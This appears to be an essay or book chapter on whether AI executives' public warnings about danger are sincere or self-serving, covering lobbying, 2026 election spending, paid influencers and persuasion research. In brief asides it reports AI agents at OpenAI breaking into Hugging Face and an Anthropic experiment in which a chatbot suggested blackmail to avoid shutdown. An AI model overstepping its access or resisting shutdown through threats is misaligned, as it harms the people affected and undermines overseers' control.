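Karpf also doubts that the outside evaluators would stay independent. Bank supervisors, Amodei's model for the arrangement, have power because the government requires banks to admit them. AI evaluators would share an office with staff at Anthropic, where Karpf has seen entry-level jobs advertised at around $400,000. He predicts that evaluators earning a fifth of that would end up applying to work for the company they were checking. He compares them to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed. Amodei had asked governments to require the other companies to admit evaluators, and in November he proposed legislation that would include them, along with audits and speed limits on AI that improves itself. Part of the problem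 would remain even with such a law, since somebody would still have to match Anthropic's salaries.

Some of the evidence fits the theory of regulatory capture poorly. Anthropic endorsed SB 53, a 2025 California law whose heaviest duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. Such a law would be of little use to a company that wanted to burden small rivals. The theory fits better for models that anyone can download and run, because they compete with the paid services of Anthropic and OpenAI. In July 2026 Sacks said that treating such Chinese models as stolen property would "put a dagger through the heart" of American open development, and that Anthropic did not want the competition, according to *David Sacks Warns Anthropic Doesn't Want Competition* (2026). A ban on free Chinese models would probably help Anthropic, whatever its reasons for worrying about them.

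The request for an antitrust waiver has drawn suspicion from both left and right. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called it "a ruse". Josh Hawley, a Republican senator who often criticises technology companies, said there was "no world" in which he would let such powerful companies have a waiver. The danger is real, because competitors allowed to discuss how fast to develop models could easily go on to discuss prices. But Altman quickly gave up the request, declining to make the waiver a condition of starting safety work, which suggests that permission to form a cartel was not OpenAI's main aim.

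A warning can also protect a company's reputation. If something goes wrong later, the executive can say he warned that it might. Warnings made for this reason would probably follow embarrassing events and spread the blame. Altman's response to the Hugging Face break-in fits this pattern, since he called it a "wake-up call" for the industry even though the agents were OpenAI's. Amodei's response fits less well. Blaming OpenAI for the break-in would have been the obvious way to win its customers, but he wrote that it would be a mistake to treat it as one company's failure, and that similar though less severe incidents had happened at Anthropic.

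Timnit Gebru, whom Google dismissed as co-leader of its AI ethics team in 2020, believes that companies stoke fear of extinction "to avoid discussing actual harms, like autonomous weapons". A company following this strategy would talk about extinction most when lawmakers were listening and say little about present harms. Altman did nearly the opposite when he testified to the US Senate in May 2023. According to the book's online supplement, he listed privacy, children's safety, accuracy, disinformation, cybersecurity and economic effects, but never mentioned the threat to humanity's existence that he had described in 2015. The supplement presents this as proof that executives are two-faced, but it is also evidence against Gebru's theory. Two weeks later Altman signed the extinction statement, so he was not hiding that fear from the public. Talk of extinction could still draw attention away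 from present harms, even if executives don't intend it to.

### What a warning can cost

The most obvious risk for executives who warn of danger is that they will scare off customers. A hospital that reads about AI agents attacking targets nobody chose may decide not to give one access to its patient records. If this happened often, sales would drop after prominent warnings or customers would move to suppliers who sounded calmer, but there is little sign of either. Anthropic, whose leaders warn more than most, had been profitable for two consecutive quarters when Amodei wrote his essay, and Karpf thought it was beating OpenAI "at its own game". Some customers may even take a supplier's warnings as a sign that it is careful. But nobody knows how much Anthropic would have sold if its leaders had kept quiet, and new customers can hide the loss of old ones.

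Strict regulation could cost far more. Trump asked why industry leaders would want rules that, "if strongly implemented, will drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy", and concluded that there was a "conspiracy". People usually draw the opposite conclusion from the same premise, since a businessman who asks for a law that could ruin him is speaking against his own interest and is therefore more believable. But this argument depends on the rules being strongly implemented. An executive who expects weak rules, or expects to help write them, risks very little by asking for rules in general. If he fears regulation, he should become less enthusiastic as a bill becomes more specific, which is easy to check against his lobbying.

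Warnings can also bring lawsuits. The subscribers' case shows that even agreeing with a competitor in public can be expensive, since the companies must pay lawyers whether or not they win. If an AI agent empties somebody's bank account, the victim's lawyer can also quote the chief executive's essay and ask why he sold a product he knew might behave that way. Such evidence matters most where the victim has to prove carelessness. Constantin notes that new European Union rules, which take effect on 9 December 2026, treat standalone software as a product under strict liability, so victims there will not need to prove that the maker was at fault.

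Silence can be risky for a company about to sell shares. American law requires it to describe the main risks to its business in the prospectus, and investors who lose money can sue if it left one out. An executive who has already said publicly that AI could cause a catastrophe has little reason to leave that risk out. Warnings in a prospectus are poor evidence of either fear or salesmanship, because lawyers would insist on them anyway.

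The clearest loss in September was in share prices, but it fell on companies that had not given the warning. Nvidia's shareholders, for example, lost money because of what Amodei and Altman said. The analyst Dan Ives expected a slowdown at OpenAI and Anthropic to help Meta and other developers catch up. If he is right, a company would sacrifice much more by slowing down alone than by slowing down together with its competitors. Sacks's suggestion that the companies just stop is therefore harder to follow than it sounds, because a company that stopped alone would bear the whole loss and give up its lead to those that kept going.

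### Does the stake predict the message?

| Speaker | What he sells or invests in | What he has said |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | Claude models | Slow down together, with evaluators at every company, but do not pause |
| Sam Altman | ChatGPT | Set federal safety requirements; the public is "right to be afraid" |
| Elon Musk | Grok models | "Dario is right" |
| Satya Nadella | Software and computing services | Take time and widen outside testing |
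| Jensen Huang | AI chips | Run as fast as you can and pass no new laws |
| David Sacks | Technology start-ups | Slow down voluntarily, without a waiver or an approval system |
| Marc Andreessen | Technology start-ups | Efforts to communicate AI risks are "propaganda" |

Huang's message matches his financial interest most closely. In *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang calls for AI to be developed* (2026), he told CBS News that development should go "as fast as we can", and every new data centre is a potential order for Nvidia. *젠슨 황, 트럼프와 공개 통화⋯"AI 늦추는 전략은 잘못* (황, 2026) reports that he predicted growing investment in chips, memory, networks and power grids at the Los Angeles conference. But he also gave reasons that deserve an answer, whatever his financial interest. He said that numerical forecasts of extinction have no adequate scientific basis, and that earlier predictions about AI quickly replacing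 radiologists had failed. He treated loss of control as a serious engineering problem that better monitoring could fix.

In his 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*, Andreessen attributes some warnings about AI to self-interest. He compares the people who want AI regulated to two groups that supported the ban on alcohol in the United States in the 1920s. Baptists thought drinking was wrong, and bootleggers wanted to sell illegal whiskey at high prices. In Andreessen's version, the Baptists are sincere campaigners, and the bootleggers are chief executives who want regulation to protect them from competition. The comparison explains how a cause can have honest and self-interested supporters at once. It applies just as well to opponents of regulation, including Andreessen. Some oppose it because they love freedom, and others because they have invested in companies that the rules would affect,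 as Andreessen's firm has.

Musk's motives are harder to judge. When he signed the pause letter in March 2023, he had just registered a new AI company, xAI, and a pause would have given it time to catch up. By September 2026 his models were still behind the best, so a slowdown would again have helped him. Yet he was warning about AI in 2014, when his main businesses made cars and rockets. His stake in xAI can't explain those early warnings, though it may explain why he favors a slowdown.

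Amodei did not sign the pause letter, although Anthropic was behind OpenAI at the time and might have gained from a halt, as xAI would. By 2026 Anthropic was in the lead and he wanted to go more slowly, as the self-interested head of a leading company would. Capture therefore explains his position in 2026 better than his position in 2023. His own explanation is that the models of 2023 were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling powerful ones. In his September essay, he wrote that slowing down to study them would have been like trying to learn human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

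For Nadella and LeCun, changes in financial interest are poor predictors of changes in message. Nadella's message changed considerably between 2023 and 2026, while Microsoft kept selling much the same products. LeCun dismissed the risk of extinction from AI while he worked at Meta and has continued to do so since leaving, though he now runs a company that builds a different kind of AI from the chatbots he criticises.

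A speaker's financial interests predict his proposals better than they predict his opinion of the danger. Huang wants more building, Sacks opposes an approval system for companies like those he invests in, and Amodei wants a slowdown that preserves everyone's commercial position. But people with very similar businesses disagree about the danger, and several held their present view before they had the business.

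### Public warnings and private lobbying

A company's lobbying is a useful check on its speeches, because bills carry specific costs that speeches may not. American companies must disclose how much they spend on lobbying and which bills they discussed, but not which side they took, so the best evidence of their positions comes from letters, testimony and leaked documents.

OpenAI has supported AI regulation in general while opposing or seeking to weaken specific laws. In May 2023 Altman suggested to the Senate that a new agency should license the most powerful models. The following month Time reported that OpenAI had privately lobbied the European Union to soften its AI law, arguing that a general-purpose system such as GPT-3 was not high-risk in itself. In 2024 OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety plans for the largest models and let the state sue developers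 over catastrophes. Google and Meta also opposed the bill, and the governor vetoed it. In 2025 Altman told senators that requiring government approval before the release of powerful AI would be "disastrous", although the licensing he had suggested in 2023 is a form of government approval.

This pattern is evidence against the theory that OpenAI wanted strict rules to drive out small rivals. A company with that plan would have welcomed SB 1047, which applied only to models extremely expensive to train. The pattern fits a simpler motive of sounding responsible while avoiding regulation. Altman may also have changed his mind or thought each bill was badly written. But people who judged OpenAI by his speeches would have expected a different lobbying record.

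Anthropic's record is closer to its speeches. It asked for changes that weakened SB 1047, then wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. This endorsement was lukewarm, but it was more support than its competitors gave. Musk said that California should probably pass the bill. Because it would have covered his own company, his statement went slightly against his interests, which makes it better evidence of his sincerity than his signature on the pause letter.

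Executives' statements have also changed over time. In February 2015, before OpenAI existed, Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". In November 2023 he said that he didn't think people were all going to go extinct, and an optimistic essay he published in September 2024 did not mention extinction. In September 2026 he was again telling people they were right to be afraid. If he mainly used fear to raise money, his warnings should have been strongest when OpenAI was seeking the most. Yet the company raised $6.6 billion in October 2024 and arranged a further $40 billion in March 2025, when he was more optimistic. His renewed warnings came before a planned share offering, which is consistent with the argument that they are marketing, but also just after OpenAI's own agents had broken into Hugging Face, which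 would be a sincere reason for alarm.

Amodei's tone has moved less. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), he warned about the risks of powerful AI but also told readers to avoid "doomerism", meaning quasi-religious thinking about those risks. Quartz thought the essay also read as "a positioning statement". In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compared political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello. By September he wanted the industry to slow down, but in his November essay he still called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable".

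A sceptic will notice that each of these positions allowed Anthropic to keep building. Amodei answers that his company has several times given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. Outsiders would need to know what it gave up, and when, before they could treat this as evidence of sincerity. He has also said that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that AI could not be built safely, but this promise commits the company to little until somebody specifies what evidence would persuade it.

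### Do other industries advertise their dangers?

People who defend the warnings often say that no industry advertises its own dangers, so AI executives must mean what they say. The best supporting example is the oil industry. In a 2023 Science article, Geoffrey Supran, Stefan Rahmstorf and Naomi Oreskes reported that 63 to 83 percent of the climate projections made by scientists at Exxon, later ExxonMobil, between 1977 and 2003 accurately forecast later warming. But in public, the company stressed how uncertain the science was.

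Exxon's managers had a plain reason to do this, since the obvious remedy for climate change is to burn less oil. If AI companies were in the same position, we would expect their leaders to be calm in public and frightened in private. If executives were instead exaggerating the danger on purpose, as the cynical form of the marketing argument holds, we would expect them to sound alarmed in public and be calm in private. Internal emails could show which is right, and the subscribers' lawsuit or a later one may make some public. Coxon says the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone, which suggests that views at Anthropic are much the same in private as in public.

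The scientists who developed gene splicing warned of its dangers themselves. In 1974 a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg publicly asked colleagues worldwide to postpone certain experiments because they might create a dangerous microbe. Researchers largely complied. In February 1975 about 140 of them met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, and agreed to resume most of the work under safety rules that were stricter for more dangerous experiments. This is the closest precedent for pacing AI development, and it shows that experts will sometimes slow their own work.

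Gene splicing was hardly an industry yet, however. The researchers risked delaying their work and letting a rival publish first, but they had no shareholders and had not spent billions on laboratories that would stand idle. Herbert Boyer, who signed the 1974 letter, co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976, after the pause ended. The scientists also gained from their restraint. They largely wrote the rules themselves, and bills to regulate the research failed in Congress over the next few years. A critic of Amodei could cite Asilomar as an early case of experts who used a sincere warning to keep control of their own regulation. The feared microbe never appeared, which may mean that the rules worked or that the danger was small.

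Computer security companies routinely advertise danger because they sell the remedy. Early in 1992 John McAfee, whose company made antivirus software, said that a virus called Michelangelo might strike as many as five million computers on 6 March. The reported damage was to several thousand machines. By then, frightened people had bought a lot of antivirus software, and McAfee's company went public that October. The virus did destroy data, but McAfee, whose estimate made the news, had a business reason to prefer a large one.

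Frontier developers resemble both Exxon and McAfee because they sell the product they call dangerous and also offer protection from it. Amodei wrote in November that carefully built AI systems are likely to be "among our best tools" for defending against AI that others build carelessly or misuse. A bank that fears attacks by AI agents may well buy AI to defend itself. If executives' warnings were mainly advertisements for such protection, we would expect them to focus on the dangers of other companies' models and recommend buying their own. McAfee never proposed selling less antivirus software, whereas Amodei, in his September essay, asks for limits on Anthropic's own models while also promoting its safety practices.

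## Who gets quoted, and who pays to be heard?

A chief executive who thinks AI is dangerous can publish an essay and expect newspapers to repeat it, but a tenant who thinks she was unfairly refused a flat because of screening software needs an interested reporter or a campaign group with enough money to take up her case.

### Whom reporters quote

*An Industry-Led Debate*, a much-cited 2018 Reuters Institute study by J. Scott Brennen and colleagues at Oxford University, examined eight months of AI coverage in six mainstream British news outlets. Nearly 60 percent of the articles centred on companies' products, announcements or initiatives, according to the Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*. Industry supplied 33 percent of the sources, almost twice as many as universities did, which would put universities at roughly 17 percent and everyone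 else, including governments and campaign groups, at about half.

These are shares of "unique" sources, so a person quoted thirty times presumably counted once. If reporters quoted the same few executives repeatedly, industry's share of quotations was higher than 33 percent. Sorting people by employer also works badly for anyone with two employers, such as Geoffrey Hinton before he left Google.

Brennen and his colleagues found that the outlets often repeated companies' self-interested claims about the value of AI. Their count predates ChatGPT, and governments and campaigners have had far more to say about AI since then, so industry's share may well have fallen. In 2018 most executives were promising benefits, but some now predict catastrophe, so reporters who rely on them can spread alarm as well as optimism.

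Reporters have practical reasons to rely on companies. When a company releases a new model, it can give a reporter on deadline a press release, a demonstration and an interview with an executive within hours. A professor who has never used the model can offer only general remarks, and may not be available in time. The communication scholar Oscar Gandy called such free material an "information subsidy" in 1982, because it lowers the cost of producing news. AI companies can also decide who tries a model before its release, so a reporter may worry about losing her early access if she annoys one. They have also hired many of the people who would otherwise be independent experts.

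Warnings are also easier to report when they take the form of an event. An open letter with famous signatures, a resignation or an essay by Dario Amodei gives a reporter a date and somebody to quote. Gradual harms, such as a slight bias in software that ranks job applicants, rarely provide either.

The subject of a story also affects whom a reporter calls. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* is about safety campaigners who recruit video makers, and most of the people it quotes belong to one of those two groups. The article says "most AI experts" think claims of imminent danger to humanity have no scientific support, but it doesn't name or quote any of these experts.

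### The money in the 2026 elections

People with enough money can pay to publicize their views without relying on reporters to quote them. In American elections, they can give to a super PAC, a committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on campaigns but must name its donors. They can also give to certain nonprofits that keep donors' names secret, which critics call "dark money" groups.

Two networks did most of the AI spending on the 2026 elections for Congress. Leading the Future, which began in August 2025, wants light regulation and a single national rulebook that would override state laws (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Public First started a few months later to oppose it and wants stronger safeguards. Each network has one arm for Democrats and another for Republicans. Molly White has tracked both networks in *Leading the Future*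 and *Public First*, published by her newsletter, Citation Needed. Her count for Public First stops before the last days of the campaign and leaves a small part of the total unassigned.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Largest known donors | Investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, $25 million each; OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna, $12.5 million each | Anthropic, $40 million to the parent nonprofit; Amodei, $1 million |
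| Spending counted | $37.6 million in 50 races | $23.3 million in 14 races |
| Supporting Republicans | $18.8 million | $6.5 million |
| Supporting Democrats | $10.6 million | $15.6 million |
| Opposing Republicans | Nothing | $0.8 million |
| Opposing Democrats | $8.2 million | Nothing |

Stan reported from White's figures that AI super PACs, including smaller groups, spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) reports that cryptocurrency committees spent about $170 million, so AI was not the technology industry's most expensive cause.

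The networks' fundraising totals are harder to establish. White's page puts Leading the Future's total at $80.8 million, while *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) puts it at $125 million. The network itself claimed more than $140 million by April, including affiliated groups (Axios, *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up*, 2026). Public First's parent nonprofit, Public First Action, said in June that it had raised more than $80 million (Axios, *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*, 2026). Even if that sum includes all of Anthropic's $40 million, about half would have come from donors the group does not have to name.

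*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic prohibited the use of its gifts for election work. The restriction matters less than it seems to, because if a group receives one gift for research and another without restrictions, it can pay staff with the research gift and spend the other on campaign advertisements. Amodei and five colleagues also gave about $3.2 million directly to the network's super PACs, with no reported restriction of this kind.

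By late June, groups that favour stricter AI rules had outspent their opponents, by nearly $28 million to $22 million, Fortune (2026) reported. But industry had more money in reserve. Leading the Future still held about $31 million in July, while Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC backed by tech workers, had less than $400,000, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). Employees of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had together given Public First more than $2 million, so some OpenAI staff were paying to defeat Leading the Future while their company's president was funding it.

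Several large sums fall outside the $79 million. Meta put $45 million into a group that fights state AI bills and was putting another $65 million into two more super PACs, according to Axios' *The AI influence network's power players* (2026). Innovation Council Action, a nonprofit aligned with the Trump administration's AI policy, pledged $100 million, according to The Nation (2026), but may not have spent it all.

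The networks fought hardest over a Democratic primary in New York City, where they spent $21.3 million for and against Alex Bores, a state legislator who had co-written New York's law on frontier developers. Public First spent more than half of its money supporting Bores, who lost to Micah Lasher. But the result was hardly a victory for light regulation, because Lasher, who won with 39 percent of the vote, had promised to pursue the same rules.

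After that the networks became cautious. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested races in the general election. The most Leading the Future spent on such a race was $4.8 million to support Darline Graham, a Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina. Graham lost to Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline." Sam Altman had already said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

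### Which dangers the advertisements mentioned

Much of this money bought advertisements that were not about AI. Koltai examined more than 300 online video campaigns and found that they often left AI out. In Utah, Leading the Future paid for a video praising a Democrat who "fought back against MAGA". In Texas, it praised a Republican as a "MAGA warrior". Public First's committees also sounded friendly or hostile to Trump depending on the audience. The Texas Tribune (2026) found that most of the AI committees' advertisements in Texas did not explicitly mention AI, and Fortune (2026) reported that similar advertisements in the Illinois primaries were mainly about resisting Trump.

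This makes sense if the donors mainly want to influence lawmakers. A candidate who wins with a network's help has a reason to listen to it, even if voters never learn what it wanted. White similarly argues that the crypto committees' influence in Congress rests largely on lawmakers' fear of them. The $79 million is therefore a poor measure of how much voters heard about AI, let alone its dangers.

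When advertisements did mention dangers, they were usually about present harms. In February, Public First Action warned viewers in northern New Jersey that Congress could leave them exposed to harm from AI. *Backed by Anthropic, a Super PAC Group Begins an Ad Blitz* (The New York Times, 2026) reports that the advertisement opened with artificial pictures of smiling women and artificial headlines. *AI reshaping politics* (Jewish World Review) reports that a super PAC funded by the San Francisco billionaire Chris Larsen supported Bores with complaints about "giant data centers, draining our water supply, relentless noise" and the loss of millions of jobs. Donors who worry about losing control of AI apparently did not expect that concern to win a congressional race.

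Candidates and parties took up the same complaints. Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026) lists 136 races for Congress or governor in which campaigns advertised between July and October about holding technology companies to account. The messages came from 125 Democratic and 28 Republican campaigns. They most often tied the companies and their data centres to the cost of living or to corruption in Washington, and some estimates put the spending at $60 million. Tech Oversight is a campaign group that favours stricter rules and was hoping for a Democratic victory, so it had a reason to make the theme look large. Its search used phrases such as "data center", "big tech" and "kids online", so it could miss advertisements about extinction or automation that used none of them, and include complaints about social media that had little to do with AI.

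Campaigns usually test a message in polls before they spend much on it, so the messages they choose show what professional persuaders think will work. But Democrats were still testing the power of anxiety about AI when they spent $4 million in one week on advertisements in four House races, according to *In the first "AI election," Democrats launch an ad blitz* (Curi, 2026).

### Paid creators

Television advertisements in American elections must name the group that paid for them, but a paid message on TikTok or YouTube can look like the opinion of someone the viewer has followed for years.

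Build American AI, a dark money nonprofit affiliated with Leading the Future, has paid influencers to promote the industry's case. WIRED's *A Dark-Money Campaign Is Paying Influencers* (2026) reports that marketing agencies offered creators deals such as $5,000 for one TikTok video about the threat from Chinese AI. A staff member at SM4, the agency running the campaign, said the client wanted creators to explain "why beating China is so important". One sample script from Build American AI began "I just learned that China is trying really hard to beat the US" and went on to warn that China might get personal data from the speaker and her children and take American jobs. The industry's campaign therefore also appealed to fear, but it implied that the remedy was to build AI faster.

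The words "I just learned" are the most troubling part of that script, because they present a paid message as a personal discovery. An honest label could name Build American AI, but viewers still wouldn't learn from it who funds the group, which does not have to disclose its donors.

Safety groups also pay creators. All the videos on the YouTube channel of ControlAI, a British nonprofit that campaigns against superintelligent AI, drew just over 8,000 views in total in 2025 and 2026. One paid collaboration with a creator drew 1.6 million, and an episode of the science series SciShow that it sponsored drew 1.8 million. The Future of Life Institute has funded 30 projects since it started a digital media scheme in 2025, and its application form says it plans to spend $100,000 a month. At the rate agencies offered for the China videos, that would buy 20 TikToks a month.

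The Frame Fellowship supports experienced creators for eight weeks. The Philadelphia Inquirer described a group of about a dozen, including one who used to make videos about romance novels. During those weeks, they had to devote 60 percent of their output to AI's effects on society, which could include workplace automation as well as catastrophe. Janet Oganah, who posts on TikTok as JatGPT, mostly covers AI and jobs.

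A rule about topics leaves creators freer than a script does. Hank Green, who made a paid post with ControlAI for SciShow, said he leaned towards thinking it "silly" that AI would kill everyone, and he also interviewed critics of AI hype on his own channel without a sponsor. But a fellowship's organisers still choose which creators to admit and which experts those creators meet, and a creator who hopes for further support may prefer not to disappoint the organisers. A fellowship is also harder to disclose. YouTube requires creators to declare a sponsored video, but a viewer who sees one clip from an eight-week fellowship may not know that an organisation set a quota for the subject.

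Video makers, like sponsors, have an interest in exaggeration, because a more frightening title can attract a larger audience even when no sponsor is involved. Drew Spartz, who runs a YouTube channel about AI safety called Species, made a video about an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot suggested it might use blackmail to avoid being shut down. Few people watched. Spartz then replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", based on a detail from deep in Anthropic's paper, and the video reached 10 million views.

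### Did donors manufacture the alarm?

Over the past decade, wealthy technology donors have spent hundreds of millions of dollars on nonprofits and grants to urge powerful institutions to take existential risk from AI seriously. The most influential include Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook who gives through Coefficient Giving, and Jaan Tallinn, an early figure at Skype. David Sacks, who recently started his own AI super PAC, calls the result "the Doomer Industrial Complex" and blames it for consumers' dislike of AI.

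The polls give little support to the idea that the donors produced that dislike. If they had, people should fear what the donors fear, and their concern should have grown once the donors began paying for publicity. Pew's measure of general concern about AI jumped in 2023 and has barely changed since, while the big push to recruit creators began only around 2025. Job loss worries far more people than a machine takeover does. The Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing specialists who work on AI safety, found that the public ranked existential risk lowest among the concerns it studied. Seismic has an interest in finding low concern that marketing could raise, but Jain's poll for The Argument found a similar result. The videos may still have contributed to the alarm of September 2026, which came after the recruiting had started.

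Sacks has a better case about institutions. The grants helped train people who now work in AI laboratories, universities, think tanks and the federal government. A reporter looking for an independent expert on loss of control may well reach someone whose training or salary was funded by one of these donors. That expert may be right, but the opinions of experts who share a donor are not fully independent of one another.

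Moskovitz and Tallinn also invested early in Anthropic, so they could profit from rules that favour the company but would lose from a ban on the models it sells. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who criticises the company's safety practices, denies that safety campaigners raise the alarm to help AI companies. He worries instead that many are "too cozy" with the companies and avoid proposing anything that would hurt them much. If he is right, those ties lead campaigners to demand less than their fears would justify.

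### Money in universities and newsrooms

Industry money in universities raises the same suspicion. In 2021 Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla studied computer science professors at four leading North American universities. Just over half of those whose funding they could trace had taken money from large technology companies. Companies can also provide computing power and access to models, which a professor may need more than cash. In O'Donovan and colleagues' survey, company researchers were more likely to think the public worries too much. Their salaries may be one reason, though people who are relaxed about AI may also be more willing to take jobs at AI companies.

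In 1998 Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero compared 106 review articles on whether secondhand smoke harms health. Among reviews whose authors had ties to the tobacco industry, 94 percent concluded that secondhand smoke was not harmful, compared with 13 percent of the others. The authors had much the same published evidence available, so such a large gap is hard to explain without the industry's influence, including its choice of whom to fund. A fair test of AI funding would compare researchers with industry funding, safety funding or neither on one specific question, such as whether a given model can help an amateur make a weapon. Until somebody does this, industry or safety funding is a reason to check a paper's methods, but not to reject its results.

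Newsrooms also take money from both AI companies and funders of AI safety work. The Philadelphia Inquirer's article on safety campaigners includes a notice that The Washington Post has a content partnership with OpenAI. Transformer, which covered the online reaction to the attack on Altman's home, belongs to the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which has received grants from Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy. An editor who is independent of a funder's opinions can still depend on its money to employ a full-time AI reporter. Such funding may affect which subjects get a reporter more than what the reporter writes.

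### Harms without a rich sponsor

Moskovitz and Tallinn fund warnings about loss of control, and Andreessen and Horowitz fund warnings about losing to China. No comparable donor in the 2026 spending backs warnings about discrimination. Merve Hickok, president of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, a nonprofit concerned with fairness and accountability, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that money for the two opposing camps had polarised the field while AI's effects on civil rights needed more attention. Her own group competes for that attention, but civil rights hardly feature in accounts of the advertisements, which partly supports her view.

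Complaints about data centres had no rich sponsor at first either, but they became some of the most widely heard. By July local opponents had blocked or delayed dozens of projects worth billions of dollars, according to Brookings' *Data center backlash signals a fight over AI power* (2026). Most of the money was on the other side. In August Build American AI said it had $50 million in the bank and announced a campaign to defend data centre construction, starting in Kansas, Ohio and Wisconsin, Sludge (2026) reported. Axios' *AI advocacy group launches data center push in battleground states* (2026) described the group as promising to protect "families, communities and the environment". In November voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures, and Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, credited anger about them with helping Democrats win. Larsen's super PAC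 and the candidates eventually paid to spread the complaint, but it was already popular by then.

Lack of money therefore doesn't always keep a risk claim from being heard. It is difficult to say whether it has kept claims about discrimination from being heard, because Brennen and colleagues sorted sources by employer rather than by the harm they described, and the spending records list candidates rather than topics. The effects of data centres are also easier to notice than discrimination. A family can see a data centre from the road, compare this year's electricity bill with last year's, and vote against the next data centre. A tenant rejected by screening software may never learn that software was involved, or that it accepted other people with similar records. Somebody has to pay an investigator to compare thousands of applications before the tenant has anything to tell a reporter.

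## Do people discount a warning from someone who profits?

Money influences which warnings about AI reach the public, and people who know about the money may believe the warnings less. Psychologists have studied this kind of discounting since the 1950s, mostly with speakers outside technology. People are generally wary of a speaker whose message serves his own interests and unusually impressed by one whose message seems to hurt him. This is hard to apply to AI executives because people disagree about whether the warnings help or hurt the executives who give them.

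### The criminal who wanted stricter courts

In 1966 Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams published the best-known experiment on statements that go against the speaker's own interest. Participants read what looked like a newspaper interview about the courts, either with Joe "the Shoulder" Napolitano, a convicted drug dealer, or with a respected public official. Each man argued for stricter courts in one version and for more lenient courts in another. When Napolitano asked for leniency, readers' opinions moved slightly in the opposite direction. When he asked for stricter courts, he was about as persuasive as the official.

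Rozenberg Quarterly's *being human chapter 8 persuasion*, a textbook chapter, uses Napolitano's case to illustrate the rule that people trust speakers who have nothing to gain. Napolitano also had something to lose, but that may not have made him any more persuasive, because later research found that reluctant witnesses were more persuasive than biased ones but no more persuasive than neutral ones. An executive who warns against his own interest might therefore be believed as much as a disinterested professor, but probably not more.

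### Knowing one side and telling one side

In an experiment published in 1978, Alice Eagly, Wendy Wood and Shelly Chaiken separated two reasons for suspecting a speaker. According to Wood's *Generality of the causal inference mediation of opinion change* (1978), participants read about a small western town whose main company had to change how it disposed of waste. A major change would risk financial trouble for the company, while a gradual one would risk permanently polluting the local river. The description left participants neutral. They then read a campaign speech in which a lawyer running for mayor argued for protecting the river.

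The researchers varied what participants knew about the lawyer. Some learned that he had been affiliated with environmental interests, which suggested that he might know only one side of the issue (a "knowledge bias"). Others learned that he was speaking to environmentalists and business owners who depended on tourism, which suggested that he might be saying only what they wanted to hear (a "reporting bias"). In other versions, he had industrial connections or was speaking to the company's workers, so his speech came as a surprise.

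Both suspicions made the lawyer less persuasive, but for different reasons. Participants thought the lawyer with environmental connections was sincere but had a distorted view of the facts. They thought the lawyer with the friendly audience was insincere, and they also doubted his position.

Disputes about AI executives' motives are mostly about reporting bias, such as whether Dario Amodei says what investors want to hear. But an AI safety researcher can be sincere and still have a knowledge bias if he has spent ten years among people who share his fears. A chip company engineer who is optimistic about AI could have the same bias. Proof that these people are honest would remove the suspicion of reporting bias, but not of knowledge bias.

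Petty, Fleming and colleagues (2002) wrote that research had "consistently" found that speakers seemed more trustworthy when they took an unexpected position. Wood was more cautious, noting that the effect had not always appeared and that few researchers had measured what listeners expected the speaker to say. She cites a 1968 experiment by Koeske and Crano in which speakers who said what people expected lost a little credibility but were just as persuasive as speakers people knew nothing about. Self-interest may therefore weaken a message less than comparisons with surprising speakers suggest.

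Surprise may also fail to persuade when a claim is too far from what the listener already thinks. Wood drew on social judgment theory, which holds that people tend to reject such claims. A listener who finds human extinction by AI absurd may decide that an executive who predicts it is foolish or scheming, even if the prediction seems bad for his business.

*The Persuasiveness of Source Credibility* (2004), a review of five decades of research, concludes that highly credible speakers generally persuade people better than less credible ones, but that high credibility can sometimes be a liability. In a 1978 experiment by Brian Sternthal, Ruby Dholakia and Clark Leavitt, people who already favoured a proposed consumer protection agency supported it more strongly after hearing from a moderately credible speaker than from a highly credible one. The researchers attributed this to people supplying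 more of their own arguments when they doubted that the speaker could make the case for them. Many Americans were worried about AI before its executives began warning about it, so hearing a warning from an executive they distrust may not reduce their concern much.

### Which way does the bias run?

Birnbaum and Stegner (1979) defined a source's expertise as how closely people think the source's reports correlate with the facts, and bias as how far, and in which direction, people expect those reports to miss the truth on average. In their experiment, participants judged the value of used cars from other people's estimates. These sources differed in mechanical skill and in whether they were friends of the buyer, friends of the seller or independent. Bias mattered more when the source was an expert, presumably because participants gave little weight to estimates from a friend who knew little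 about cars anyway.

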